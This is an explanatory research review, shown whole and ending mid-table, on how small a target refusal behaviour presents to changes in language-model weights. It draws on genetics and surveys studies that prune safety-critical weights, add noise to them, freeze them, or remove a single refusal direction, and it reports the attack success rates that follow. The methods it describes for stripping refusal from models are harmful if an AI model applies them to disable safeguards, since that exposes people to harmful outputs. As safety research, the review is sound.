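# How large a target safety behavior presents to changes in a neural network's weights

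## What a mutational target is, and how the idea applies to trained networks

The mutational target size of a trait is the amount of a genome where a change would alter that trait. Geneticists use the idea to explain why some traits change quickly under random mutation while others hardly change. A trained neural network is like a genome in that its behavior depends on a long list of stored values, and changing those values can change the behavior. In a language model, these values are the weights, which are numbers learned in training. One behavior that depends on them is refusal, where the model declines requests for help with something harmful.

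The number of weights that carry refusal matters in practice because people often alter the weights of published models. They train a model further on a new task, or round its weights so that it fits on a smaller machine, and refusal sometimes weakens as a result. If only a few weights carry refusal, one might expect random changes to nearly always miss them. One might also expect that anyone who knows where those weights are can easily remove refusal. Both expectations can be tested, but "few" and "change" can each mean several things in a network, so both terms must be defined first.

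### Target size in genetics

The rate at which mutations alter a trait is roughly the mutation rate per site multiplied by the number of sites that affect the trait. *The Impact of Population Demography and Selection on the Genetic Architecture* simulates complex traits, with a target made up of sites in protein-coding DNA where a mutation would change a protein and, through it, the trait. The simulations assume a mutation rate of 1 in 100 million per site per generation, and targets of 70,000 and 140,000 sites. The smaller target therefore receives a new mutation in about one genome copy in 1,400 each generation, and the larger in about one in 700. Doubling the target doubles the supply of new variation, even though the mutation rate per site stays the same.

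Sites do not all mutate at the same rate, so the exact quantity is a sum over sites rather than a simple product. *Distribution of mutation rates challenges evolutionary predictability* uses this sum for whole genetic pathways and simulates how far uneven rates can outweigh the effect of size. Even when the mean rate was up to 100 times the most common rate, pathways with 25 times as many sites still mutated more often in most cases. With a smaller difference in size, a few unusually mutable sites would presumably be more likely to determine which pathway mutates more often.

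In *A broad mutational target explains a fast rate of phenotypic evolution*, Besnard, Picao-Osorio and colleagues (2020) worked out why one trait in nematode worms evolves quickly. The worm's vulva develops from six precursor cells, and the fate of one of them, P3.p, evolves much faster than the fates of the other five. In some worms P3.p divides once, and in others it fuses with the surrounding epidermis without dividing. Its fate could depend on a few stretches of DNA that mutate unusually often (mutational hotspots), or on a large mutational target, meaning a great many genes that each mutate at an ordinary rate.

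The team used mutation accumulation lines, families of worms in which a single self-fertilizing worm founds each generation, so natural selection has little chance to remove new mutations. After 250 generations, they picked six lines in which the frequency of P3.p division differed from the ancestor's by 19% to 53%. These lines carried 595 new mutations in total, about a hundred each. In each of five lines, they traced the difference to a single mutation by crossing the worms back to their ancestors, then confirmed the cause by editing the ancestor's genome.

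The five mutations were in five different genes. Only one of these genes belonged to the signaling pathway that biologists already associated with this cell. Two were general regulators of gene activity, and two had no known function. The positions also did not look like mutation hotspots, since none of the 3,469 mutations in 75 other accumulation lines fell at any of the five.

Besnard and colleagues concluded that P3.p evolves fast because its mutational target is broad. Their evidence against hotspots is good, but it is weaker on the size of typical effects. They chose lines with large changes because large effects are easier to map, so the study cannot rule out an important role for large single effects.

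Yang and Rifkin (2020), in *A larger target leads to faster evolution*, attribute the target's breadth to the cell's position at the far end of a gradient of signaling molecules. The concentration there is close to the level at which the cell switches between dividing and not dividing, so slight disturbances in many unrelated processes can change whether it divides. On this account, the size of a target depends partly on how close the trait is to a threshold. Refusal is also a choice between two outcomes, so by the same reasoning a model that only just refuses a request would present a larger target than one that refuses by a wide margin.

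### Weights, refusal and three kinds of change

A language model represents text as lists of numbers called activations. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by grids of numbers called weight matrices. The weight in row i and column j sets how strongly the j-th incoming number contributes to the i-th outgoing one. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 7 billion weights, which stay fixed while the model runs, whereas the activations differ with every prompt.

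Developers turn such a network into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. To measure refusal, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave Llama 2 chat models 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful when the reply lacked the stock phrases of a refusal. The attack success rate is the share of requests that succeed. This measure is crude because a broken model that produces gibberish also counts as a success. Researchers therefore also report utility, which is how well the model does on ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues measured it as average accuracy on six standard tests of reading and reasoning. If a change to the weights raises attack success while utility holds steady, it has damaged safety in particular rather than the model as a whole.

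Changes to a network's weights can be random, incidental or targeted in relation to refusal. A random change, such as adding noise to every weight, is made without regard to what any weight does. An incidental change, such as fine-tuning on mathematics problems or rounding the weights to save memory, has plenty of structure, but that structure serves another purpose. A targeted change is chosen for its effect on safety behavior, such as deleting the weights that matter most for refusal. A mutation in a worm is most like a random change, and genetics helps least with incidental changes.

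Any comparison between the three also has to hold the size of the change constant, because finding that a large targeted change does more harm than a tiny random one would prove little. All the weights can be written as one long vector, and a change to them is another vector. The relative size of the change is its length divided by the length of the weights it alters. For example, a change of length 1 to weights of length 50 has a relative size of 2%.

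### Three ways to measure a target

The most literal counterpart of a genetic target is a number of weights. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of weights matter for safety but not for utility.

A second measure is the number of directions in which a change to the weights affects the behavior. The n weights of a model are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and any change to them is an arrow from that point. Refusal might be sensitive to arrows in a few directions and unaffected by the rest. The number of directions can be very different from the number of weights. For example, adding the same small amount to every weight changes all of them but is a move in one direction.

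The number of weights a change alters can be very different from the change's rank. A rank-one change to a weight matrix can be written as a column vector times a row vector. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it can alter all 16.8 million weights, although 8,192 numbers describe it completely. A change can also have high rank while altering a minority of the weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, but in the four models where they computed the rank of the changes, it was above 99% of the maximum possible.

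One can also count directions among the activations instead of the weights, and a single direction there appears to control much of refusal.

The remaining measure is the volume of the space of possible weights that preserves the behavior. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from the trained weights and move in a straight line until the model's predictions have changed by more than a set threshold. The distance covered is the radius in that direction, and the radii in all directions enclose a region whose size they call the local volume. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate that randomly drawn starting weights would have a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of falling inside the region.

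Scherlis and Belrose's threshold concerns the model's predictions in general. Replacing it with a limit on the attack success rate would give the volume in which refusal survives, and a large volume would correspond to a small target. The volume is hard to estimate because a few very long radii account for nearly all of it, and random sampling misses them. Scherlis and Belrose found that plain sampling gives answers millions of orders of magnitude too low. For random changes, though, the typical radius is more useful, and a modest number of random directions is enough to measure it.

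### How much of a random change lands in the target

Suppose refusal depends on d directions out of n. A random vector of length 1 has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1. The coordinates are interchangeable, so each square averages 1/n, and the sum of any d squares averages d/n. The part of the vector in the d-dimensional target therefore has a squared length of about d/n and a length of about √(d/n), as *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) explains.

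*Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory* (2026) gives the precise version, which adds that the squared length stays within a fraction τ of its average with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−cτ²d), where c is a constant. With hundreds of sensitive directions, a random change almost never puts much more than the average share into the target. With one direction, the bound is vacuous and the share varies widely between draws, but its average is still only 1/n.

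In a hypothetical network with 10,000 weights, suppose 100 directions in weight space affect refusal. These directions are the target. A random change of length 1 puts, on average, 1% of its squared length into the target, so it moves the network a distance of about 0.1 there. A change of the same length made entirely within the target moves the network ten times as far in those directions. Close to a well-trained model, damage grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the targeted change does about 100 times as much damage.

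In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to alignment. They measure harm as the fall in the log-probability that the model gives to the desired responses. For a random change of small length η, the expected harm is η²/2 times the average curvature over all n directions, where curvature means how sharply the model's responses shift as the weights move in a given direction. If d directions have curvature λ and the rest have none, the average is λd/n. The expected harm therefore increases with both the size of the target and its curvature. The derivation assumes that the model starts out at its best on the behavior, so the formula never gives an improvement and cannot be used to estimate how often a random change would make a model safer.

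The factor d/n compares changes of equal total length, but people usually set noise by the amount per weight. Noise of 0.01 on each of the 10,000 weights has a total length of about 1 and moves the invented network 0.1 within its target. If the network had a million weights but the same 100 sensitive directions, the same noise per weight would have a total length of about 10. The ratio d/n would fall to one in 10,000, but the greater length would offset this, and the network would again move 0.1 within its target. A low d/n therefore makes random changes weak relative to targeted ones of the same length, but does not make them harmless.

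### How often a change hits, and how much a hit matters

The comparison with genes is weakest in how many sites change at once. A mutation usually alters one site or a short run of them. The worms that Besnard and colleagues studied picked up about a hundred mutations in 250 generations, in a genome of roughly 100 million sites. Noise and rounding alter almost every weight in a model at once. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, also alters most weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that it left only 6% to 15% of them unchanged.

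Suppose that 3% of a model's weights are critical to refusal. If 100 weights are changed at random, the chance of hitting at least one critical weight is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Even the sparsest reinforcement learning that Mukherjee and colleagues examined changed 4% of the weights, which would be 280 million in a 7-billion-parameter model. If training selected them without regard to refusal, about 8 million of them would still be critical. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't protect refusal against changes of this kind. If refusal survives them, it is because each hit has little effect or because the effects largely cancel.

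Geneticists treat how often mutations hit a target and how severe their effects are as separate quantities. In the model used in *Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints*, mutations arise at a rate that depends on the target size, and each mutation's effect size comes from a separate distribution. Work on hardware faults gives some idea of how severity varies in language models, although it measures utility, not refusal.

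Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit at a time, in a weight or an activation, while three models worked through 13 sets of test questions. This is about as close to a point mutation as a network allows. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points on any test, and later layers absorbed most of the errors. The exception was the highest exponent bit in the models' 16-bit number format. Flipping it typically multiplies a small number by 65,536. On one reading test, flips of this bit in the activations cut one model's accuracy to 62.8%, while flips of any other bit left it above 80%.

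Larger amounts of damage have similar results. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), researchers ran 500 trials with different random seeds, each time flipping about 0.03% of the bits that store the main weights of OPT-125M, a small language model. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

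Some weights also matter enormously even though a random change would almost never single them out. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that setting a few particular weights to zero raised the perplexity of OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 9.59 to 42,024, and that four other models collapsed in the same way. A large weight is not necessarily critical in this sense. In five further models, removing weights chosen by magnitude had no measurable effect.

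### The hypothesis and what it predicts

The hypothesis is that safety behavior presents a small target, so random changes to the weights rarely harm it, while deliberately harming it is easy. This leads to three testable predictions.

1. Random changes should seldom damage refusal until they are large enough to damage utility too.
2. Targeted changes of the same relative size should damage refusal badly and leave utility mostly intact.
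3. Over many changes, the effects on refusal should lie mostly near zero, with a few large ones.

The hypothesis would be less plausible if modest noise in the weights destroyed a model's refusals but left its other abilities intact, or if a targeted change had to be about as large as a random one to do the same harm.

The prediction about the spread of effects fits changes that touch a few sites, where most changes miss and an occasional one hits something vital. Noise added to all the weights should behave differently if refusal depends on many directions, because nearly the same share of every draw's length then lies along those directions. Different draws of equal size should therefore do similar amounts of damage, and refusal should either survive nearly all of them or fail under nearly all of them. A wide spread between draws would suggest that only a few directions matter, or that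 a few weights matter far more than the rest.

The hypothesis makes no prediction about incidental changes until one knows whether they behave like random changes or like targeted ones. Much of the disagreement over what sparsity means is about this question. Wei and colleagues suggest that the sparsity of the safety-critical weights may help explain why fine-tuning breaks safety so easily. Springer and colleagues start from the same sparsity and derive the opposite expectation, that fine-tuning on an unrelated task should do almost no harm if it changes the weights in an effectively random direction. They offer this as a null model, or baseline, and argue that real fine-tuning departs from it.

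## Pruning studies that count safety-critical weights

The claim that safety takes up a small part of a language model usually rests on Wei and colleagues' estimate that 3% of weights are safety-critical. This understates how many weights can affect safety when changed, because their method deliberately excludes weights that serve both refusal and ordinary ability. Later searches have produced very different figures, from 1% down to 0.0005%.

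### How the search works

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero. Engineers normally do this to save memory, so they remove the weights that matter least. Wei and colleagues instead removed weights that seemed to matter most for refusal, then checked what the model could still do. They call each entry of a weight matrix a "neuron", so the 3% is a share of individual weights. Most researchers use "neuron" for a whole unit in a layer, which has thousands of incoming weights.

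Nobody can remove 7 billion weights one at a time and retest the model after each, so Wei and colleagues estimated the importance of each weight with a formula from earlier work on pruning:

importance = |weight × gradient of the loss|

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to a particular response, such as a refusal. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If a weight is 0.02 and its gradient is 0.5, setting it to zero should change the loss by about 0.01. Wei and colleagues averaged this estimated change over harmful requests paired with refusals to get each weight's safety score, and over ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers to get its utility score.

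They then took the set of weights with high safety scores and removed from it every weight that also had a high utility score. This "set difference" is the safety-critical set.

The rank version applies the same idea to directions. While a model is refusing, a weight matrix's output vectors lie mostly along a limited number of directions. Wei and colleagues found the main directions for refusals and for ordinary answers, then isolated the part of the refusal directions perpendicular to the ordinary ones. Removing that part is a low-rank change to the matrix. They report the rank of this change as a share of the matrix's full rank, which is 4,096 in the 7B model.

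The importance score is only a rough guide. It is a linear estimate made for each weight separately, so it cannot capture how millions of removals interact. It also ignores sign, so a weight that works against refusal can score as highly as one that supports it. The results Wei and colleagues got when they removed the weights are better evidence.

### Refusal and ordinary ability after the removal

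The intact Llama 2 chat models refused essentially all of the plain harmful requests. Removing 2.41% of the 7B model's weights raised attack success to 92%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 0.58 to 0.51. In the 13B model, removing 1.72% of the weights raised attack success to 96% and left accuracy at 0.54.

Wei and colleagues describe this as a mild loss of utility, which somewhat understates it. Three of the six tests offer two options and the other three usually offer four, so a model that guessed would average about 0.375. The intact 7B model beats guessing by about 0.2 and the pruned one by about 0.135, so pruning removed about a third of the model's measured ability above chance. It still damaged refusal much more than it damaged these other abilities.

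Removing ranks did less harm to both safety and accuracy than removing individual weights. In the 7B model, removing at most 96 of the 4,096 ranks (2.3%) raised attack success on plain requests to around 70% and left accuracy between 0.57 and 0.59. The claim that attack success exceeds 90% therefore holds for individual weights, but for ranks in this model only if an attacker also tampers with the prompt or with how output words are selected. In the 13B model, most of the best rank removals reached only 30% to 41% on plain requests. One reached 91%, but it lowered accuracy about as much as removing individual weights did.

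The figure of 2.5% of ranks is also an upper limit that Wei and colleagues set on their search, and fewer ranks are enough. In the 7B model, a change of rank six or less (at most about 0.15% of 4,096) did as well as a change of rank 96. Removing ranks in this model also reduced accuracy much less than removing individual weights did, relative to the loss of safety, which suggests that directions separate refusal from other abilities more cleanly than individual weights do.

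The number of weights that seem critical also depends on how demanding the test is. Wei and colleagues tested a 13B model with adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an attacker adds to a request, which they had prepared on smaller models. The suffixes never worked on the intact model. After Wei and colleagues removed less than 1% of its weights, the suffixes worked on 82% to 92% of requests, even though the same pruned models still refused at least 70% of plain requests. This resembles Yang and Rifkin's account of the worm cell, in which a trait close to its threshold presents a larger target. Removing a few weights may leave a model still refusing most plain requests but bring refusal close enough to failure that a suffix that used to fail now works.

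### Weights that refusal shares with other abilities

Wei and colleagues also removed the weights with the highest safety scores without first excluding those that matter for utility. Refusal disappeared, but accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing the single most important rank for safety cut accuracy to 0.38. Both figures are close to chance. The weights that matter most for refusal are thus largely weights the model also needs for other tasks, which makes sense because a model has to understand a request before it can decline it.

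At the cutoffs that worked best in the 7B model, about half of the weights with high safety scores also had high utility scores, judging by the sizes of the remaining sets. Discarding that half leaves the 3%.

In genetics, a site belongs to a trait's mutational target whatever else it affects. A count restricted to genes specific to the P3.p cell would have missed the two general regulators that Besnard and colleagues found. Similarly, an estimate of how often an arbitrary change harms refusal should include weights that also affect the model's usefulness, although only the separable weights matter to someone who wants a model that is both useful and compliant.

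Even the separable part is large in absolute terms, since 3% of 7 billion weights is about 200 million. If random noise of equal strength is added to every weight, the part that falls on any fixed 3% of them has about 17% of the noise's total length (the square root of 0.03). A change of the same total length confined to those weights moves them about six times as far. If damage grows with the square of the distance, the confined change does about 33 times as much damage, but the noise still disturbs all 200 million critical weights at once. The six ranks are a smaller target, and the part of the noise that falls on them has only about 4% of its total length.

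### What happens when the choice of weights is random

Removing the same number of weights at random is the most relevant comparison for the hypothesis that a small target protects against random changes. Springer and colleagues write that Wei and colleagues found that removing a random 3% of weights had a negligible effect, but this test does not appear in the text or tables of Wei and colleagues' paper.

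Wei and colleagues pruned weights at random as a baseline for another experiment, which removed the weights with the lowest safety scores. Removing 10% of the weights at random brought average accuracy in the 7B model below 0.5 and noticeably reduced safety. If the removed weights are of typical size, this change has a relative size of about 32% (the square root of 0.1), compared with 17% for removing 3%. The result shows that a large random change damages both safety and utility, as the hypothesis predicts, but it doesn't show what removing a random 3% would do.

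In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to the one that Springer and colleagues describe. They added noise to a chosen share of the weights, without deleting them, and used GPT-4o to judge the model's replies to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, adding noise to a random 3% of weights raised the attack success rate from 15.3% to 16.0%. Adding noise to the 3% ranked highest by Wei and colleagues' score raised it to 44.0%, and using Qi and colleagues' score to choose the top 3% raised it to 61.3%.

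The result for random weights was similar in the other three models in their main comparison, where attack success on HarmBench rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. On WildJailbreak, a second set of harmful requests, the change ranged from −1.4 to +2.0 points. Springer and colleagues' statement is therefore probably right, although it credits the wrong paper. But Qi and colleagues' main results give only one figure for each setting, so they do not show how much the damage varies between random draws.

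Wei and colleagues could remove up to about 55% of the 7B model's weights, starting with the lowest-scoring, while attack success on plain requests stayed close to zero. The pruned models were also slightly more robust than the intact one to attacks that change how output words are chosen. So more than half of the weights are not needed to refuse plain requests, and some of them may work slightly against safety. In the 13B model, pruning by the gradient-based score also improved robustness, but pruning by a second score, based on the size of weights and activations, reduced it.

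### Fine-tuning when the critical weights cannot change

If refusal depended on a small set of weights, freezing those weights would presumably protect it. Wei and colleagues tried this with the 7B model by freezing the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuning the rest on ordinary instructions and answers. They froze between about 10% and 67% of the whole model, far more than the 3%.

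| Share of weights frozen | Attack success after 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights slowed the loss of refusal when fine-tuning used only 10 examples, but it made almost no difference with 100, even when two-thirds of the model was frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

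This result affects how to interpret the 3%, because setting a weight to zero tests only whether refusal currently depends on it, not whether a different change to another weight could switch refusal off. A change can disable refusal by removing something it needs or by adding something that blocks it. The mutational target includes both kinds of change, whereas ablation finds only the weights that refusal already needs.

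Freezing weights seems to work better when it covers nearly all of them. Qi and colleagues let fine-tuning change only the 10% of weights that scored lowest on their measure. When they trained Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems, attack success on HarmBench rose from 15.0% to 15.6%. Training a random 10% of the weights instead raised it to 26.1%. Both models learned the mathematics about equally well, scoring about 78% on the test.

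The two experiments used different models, training data and scores, so they are not directly comparable, but their results are compatible. Freezing 67% of the weights leaves a third of the model free, including many weights of moderate importance, and training can apparently use those to get around refusal. Only changes to the least sensitive weights seem to be safe. On this evidence, the weights through which fine-tuning can undermine refusal make up much more than 3% of the model.

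### Later counts and what they count

Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, report that altering 0.19% of the weights is enough to degrade safety substantially. They studied the same 7B model and adopted Wei and colleagues' general approach, so it might seem that the target is about 15 times smaller than the original estimate. But the effect is smaller too. Removing 0.19% of the weights gave an attack success rate of 53%, and reaching 91% took 2.95%, almost exactly the original figure. Their results lie on a curve:

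| Share of weights removed | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 20% | 52.0% |
| 0.19% | 53% | 51.6% |
| 0.23% | 58% | 51.3% |
| 1.87% | 86% | 49.7% |
| 2.95% | 91% | 47.1% |

The intact model scored 52.2% on the ordinary tests, so the smallest removals barely reduced utility. The harm to refusal per weight is greatest at the start and falls quickly as more weights are removed. Any single number for the size of the target therefore depends on where on the curve one chooses to stop. Karamat and Chamon have not yet compared their removals with random ones. Even 0.19% of the model is about 13 million weights.

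The curve also differs from Wei and colleagues' results at the low end. When they removed between 0.46% and 0.94% of the same model's weights, attack success on plain requests was at most 21%. Karamat and Chamon did more than twice as much damage with less than half as many weights, using a different score and searching only one type of matrix. A better search could find a smaller set, so every count of this kind is an upper limit on the size of the smallest set that would have the same effect.

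Changing far fewer weights can be enough to bypass safety training if each change is large. Karamat and Chamon cite PrisonBreak, a 2024 attack by Coalson and colleagues that did this to language models with fewer than 25 chosen bit flips. A few large changes are not equivalent to millions of deletions, and neither count alone measures the size of a target.

*Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts neurons instead of individual weights, where a neuron is a whole row of a matrix and contains thousands of weights. Its defense acts on 0.23% of the neurons considered in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.14% in a 32-billion-parameter one. Zhao and colleagues chose these percentages in advance. They found that almost every neuron responds differently to harmful and harmless requests, so there was no natural cutoff. The defense makes the model refuse by holding the selected neurons at the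 level typical of harmful requests, rather than deleting them.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) repeats the common claim that safety relies on less than 1% of a model's parameters, citing three earlier papers. One of them, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, seems to be the same work that Zhao and colleagues cite for the claim that pruning less than 0.6% of the neurons in a layer breaks safety. These figures are not interchangeable, because the first is a share of all the model's parameters and the second is a share of one layer's neurons.

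Another difficulty is that safety neurons differ by language. Liang and colleagues identified them separately for eight languages and found relatively high overlap among widely used languages such as English. Languages with little training data overlapped less, both with English and with one another. Nearly all the other counts come from requests in English, so the set of weights that matters for refusal in any language would be larger than those counts, perhaps much larger.

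The smallest figure is for a different behavior, writing harmful answers once something has bypassed the model's refusal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights sharply reduced this ability. In an 8-billion-parameter model, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. One attack fills the prompt with hundreds of fabricated exchanges in which the model complies. Under this attack, removing these weights lowered the average harmfulness of Qwen2.5 14B's replies from 0.286 to 0.021, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the average fell from 0.425 to 0.239.

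These weights barely overlap with the ones that support refusal, and removing them makes the model safer. As a strict control, Orgad and colleagues removed random weights of matching size from the same matrices, which did not reproduce the effect. Their pruning method also failed to isolate factual knowledge. So the method is unlikely to find such a small number of weights for just any behavior.

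They also found that the separation is stronger in models that have had alignment training. They tested published checkpoints from every stage of OLMo 3 7B's training. In the early stages, removing the weights reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse more. The effect persisted when the model could not refuse, but only after developers had trained it to prefer good responses over bad ones. If this holds more widely, the size of the target depends partly on how developers train models.

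Mixture-of-experts models, which pass each piece of text through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, or experts, complicate the count further. Qi and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion at a time. Adding noise to the top 1% of weights raised attack success on HarmBench from 3.2% to 24.2%, compared with a rise from 15.3% to 59.1% in Llama 3 8B. The weights that mattered most in Qwen were in the experts of the later layers, while those in Llama were mostly in the middle of the network.

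Adding noise to the same share of weights did less damage in the mixture-of-experts model, but this may not mean that safety there has a larger target, since much of the noise presumably fell on experts that were idle for any given request. It is also unclear whether the percentage should be a share of all the weights or only of those in use at one time. One percent of all the weights is 300 million, as many as 10% of those in use. Qi and colleagues' ranking also has no utility filter, so their top 1% probably includes weights that serve ordinary abilities.

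| Study | What it counts | Share | Effect of changing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Weights important for refusal but not for utility | About 3% | Attack success above 90% |
| Karamat and Chamon | The same, in one type of matrix | 0.19% | Attack success 53% |
| Qi and colleagues | Weights with the largest estimated effect on safety, shared or not | 1% | Attack success up by 44 points in Llama 3 8B and 21 in Qwen3-30B-A3B |
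| Zhao and colleagues | Matrix rows that respond to harmful requests | 0.14% to 0.23% (chosen in advance) | The model refuses more |
| Orgad and colleagues | Weights used to write harmful answers | 0.0005% to 0.001% | The model writes fewer harmful answers |

In these studies, the selected weights have far more effect than their number would suggest. Estimates of the target's size differ, which is unsurprising because the studies count different things.

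### Whether safety has directions of its own

All of these counts assume that safety is at least partly separable from other abilities. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025, revised 2026), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues argue that it is not. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters.

Ponkshe and colleagues started with the difference between the weights of a base model and those of its aligned version. Earlier defenses had treated the main directions of this difference as a safety subspace, a set of directions in which a model stores its safety training. The team built a second candidate by training base models only on safe answers and taking the difference again. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems to get a useful update, and on unsafe answers to get a harmful one.

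For each update, they kept only the part inside the candidate subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, harmful updates should have more of their length inside it than useful ones, and keeping only that part should preserve the harm while losing most of the gain in mathematics. As controls, they repeated the procedure with directions picked at random from the same weight difference and with the main directions of a random matrix.

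The harmful updates were not concentrated in the candidate subspace. The share of squared length inside it grew in proportion to its size, and was about the same for useful updates, harmful updates and random subspaces. But a useful update along the main directions of alignment improved mathematics more than one of the same length along random directions, and a harmful update along them did more harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to any kind of change in these directions.

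The main directions are sometimes only slightly more potent than the controls. In Llama 3.2 1B, unprojected harmful fine-tuning raised average harmfulness from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept three-quarters of the directions, harmfulness was 3.66 with the main directions and about 3.55 with either control. In the smallest Qwen model, the main directions had no clear advantage, giving 1.90 against 1.92 and 1.83 for the controls. The evidence that the subspace is not specific to safety is stronger than the evidence that it is especially potent.

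They also fine-tuned models on data that was 80% mathematics and 20% unsafe answers, then tried to remove the harm by deleting the part of the update inside the candidate safety subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did the gain in mathematics. Deleting the main directions reduced harm at about the same rate as deleting random ones but reduced utility more, so the subspace was a slightly worse filter than chance.

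Finally, they compared the main directions of the updates and found that the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. If a common safety subspace existed, one would expect the most overlap between alignment and harmful fine-tuning, since they push safety in opposite directions. In the models trained only on safe answers, the useful and safety updates overlapped most.

This finding conflicts less with that of Wei and colleagues than it seems to, because the two groups mostly studied different things. Wei and colleagues removed weights and directions that a finished model uses when it refuses, while Ponkshe and colleagues studied the directions in which weights move during training. A model could rely on one set of weights to refuse and still learn to comply by changing others, and the freezing experiment suggests that this happens.

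Unlike Wei and colleagues, Ponkshe and colleagues used the main directions of the alignment update without first removing those that matter for other tasks. The closest counterpart in Wei and colleagues' work is the removal of the highest-scoring weights with no utility filter, which destroyed refusal and ordinary ability together, so the two papers agree on that point. But Wei and colleagues claim to have isolated the weights that remain after filtering, and a subspace that mixes shared and separate directions could easily hide them. A direct test would project useful and harmful updates onto the filtered directions. Ponkshe and colleagues' candidates come from training updates alone, so their results leave this question open. They show that safety is not separable where earlier defenses looked for it, but they don't rule out that it is separable elsewhere.

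The studies conflict over what sparsity implies for fine-tuning. If sparsity were the whole reason fine-tuning breaks safety so easily, keeping fine-tuning away from a small region should protect refusal. Neither Ponkshe and colleagues' filter nor Wei and colleagues' attempt at freezing did this without a matching loss of learning. Qi and colleagues' defense was more successful, but it kept training away from 90% of the model. The small set of weights seems to explain well how deletion can break refusal, but it seems to be a poor account of how training erodes it.

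Ponkshe and colleagues extended their argument from weights to activations. They found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations with largely overlapping main directions, and concluded that there is no distinct safety subspace there either. This is the least convincing part of their case, because their measure compares the directions that carry most of the activations' squared length. It could easily miss a difference between harmful and harmless requests along one direction that carries little of that length.

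## Refusal carried by about one direction

Many chat models have a single direction in their activations that controls most refusals of harmful requests. Removing it changes each weight matrix that feeds those activations by roughly 1.6% of its norm, and random noise would almost never produce the same change. Refusal is therefore easy to remove for someone who knows the direction. Billions of weights help set how far the activations lie along it, so the existence of a single direction doesn't imply that only a few weights carry refusal. Later studies have found more than one such direction.

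### How the direction is defined

At each position in a text, a language model keeps a list of activations called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it to the list. In Llama 2 7B the list has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in this space. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations in each group, at the positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

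r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share, such as the chat format, and leaves what tends to differ.

Each layer and position gives a candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on 64 further instructions and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal most, provided that adding it caused refusal and removing it barely changed the model's behavior on harmless instructions. The side effects are therefore small partly because the direction was selected for that. The main tests used fresh instructions, so the effects are real, but the method shows only that a good direction exists, and there may be others.

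### What happens without the direction

Let r̂ be r rescaled to length 1. The product r̂ᵀx is then a single number, which measures how far an activation vector x lies along the direction. Removing the direction means subtracting that part:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and position, so that no part of the network could use the direction. The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. After the change, they refused far fewer, and a separate classifier judged many more of their replies unsafe. Adding r at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

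"Necessary" needs a qualification. They also tested six of the models on 159 requests from HarmBench, with a classifier that judges whether the attack got past the model's refusal:

| Model | Attack success, intact | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
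| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
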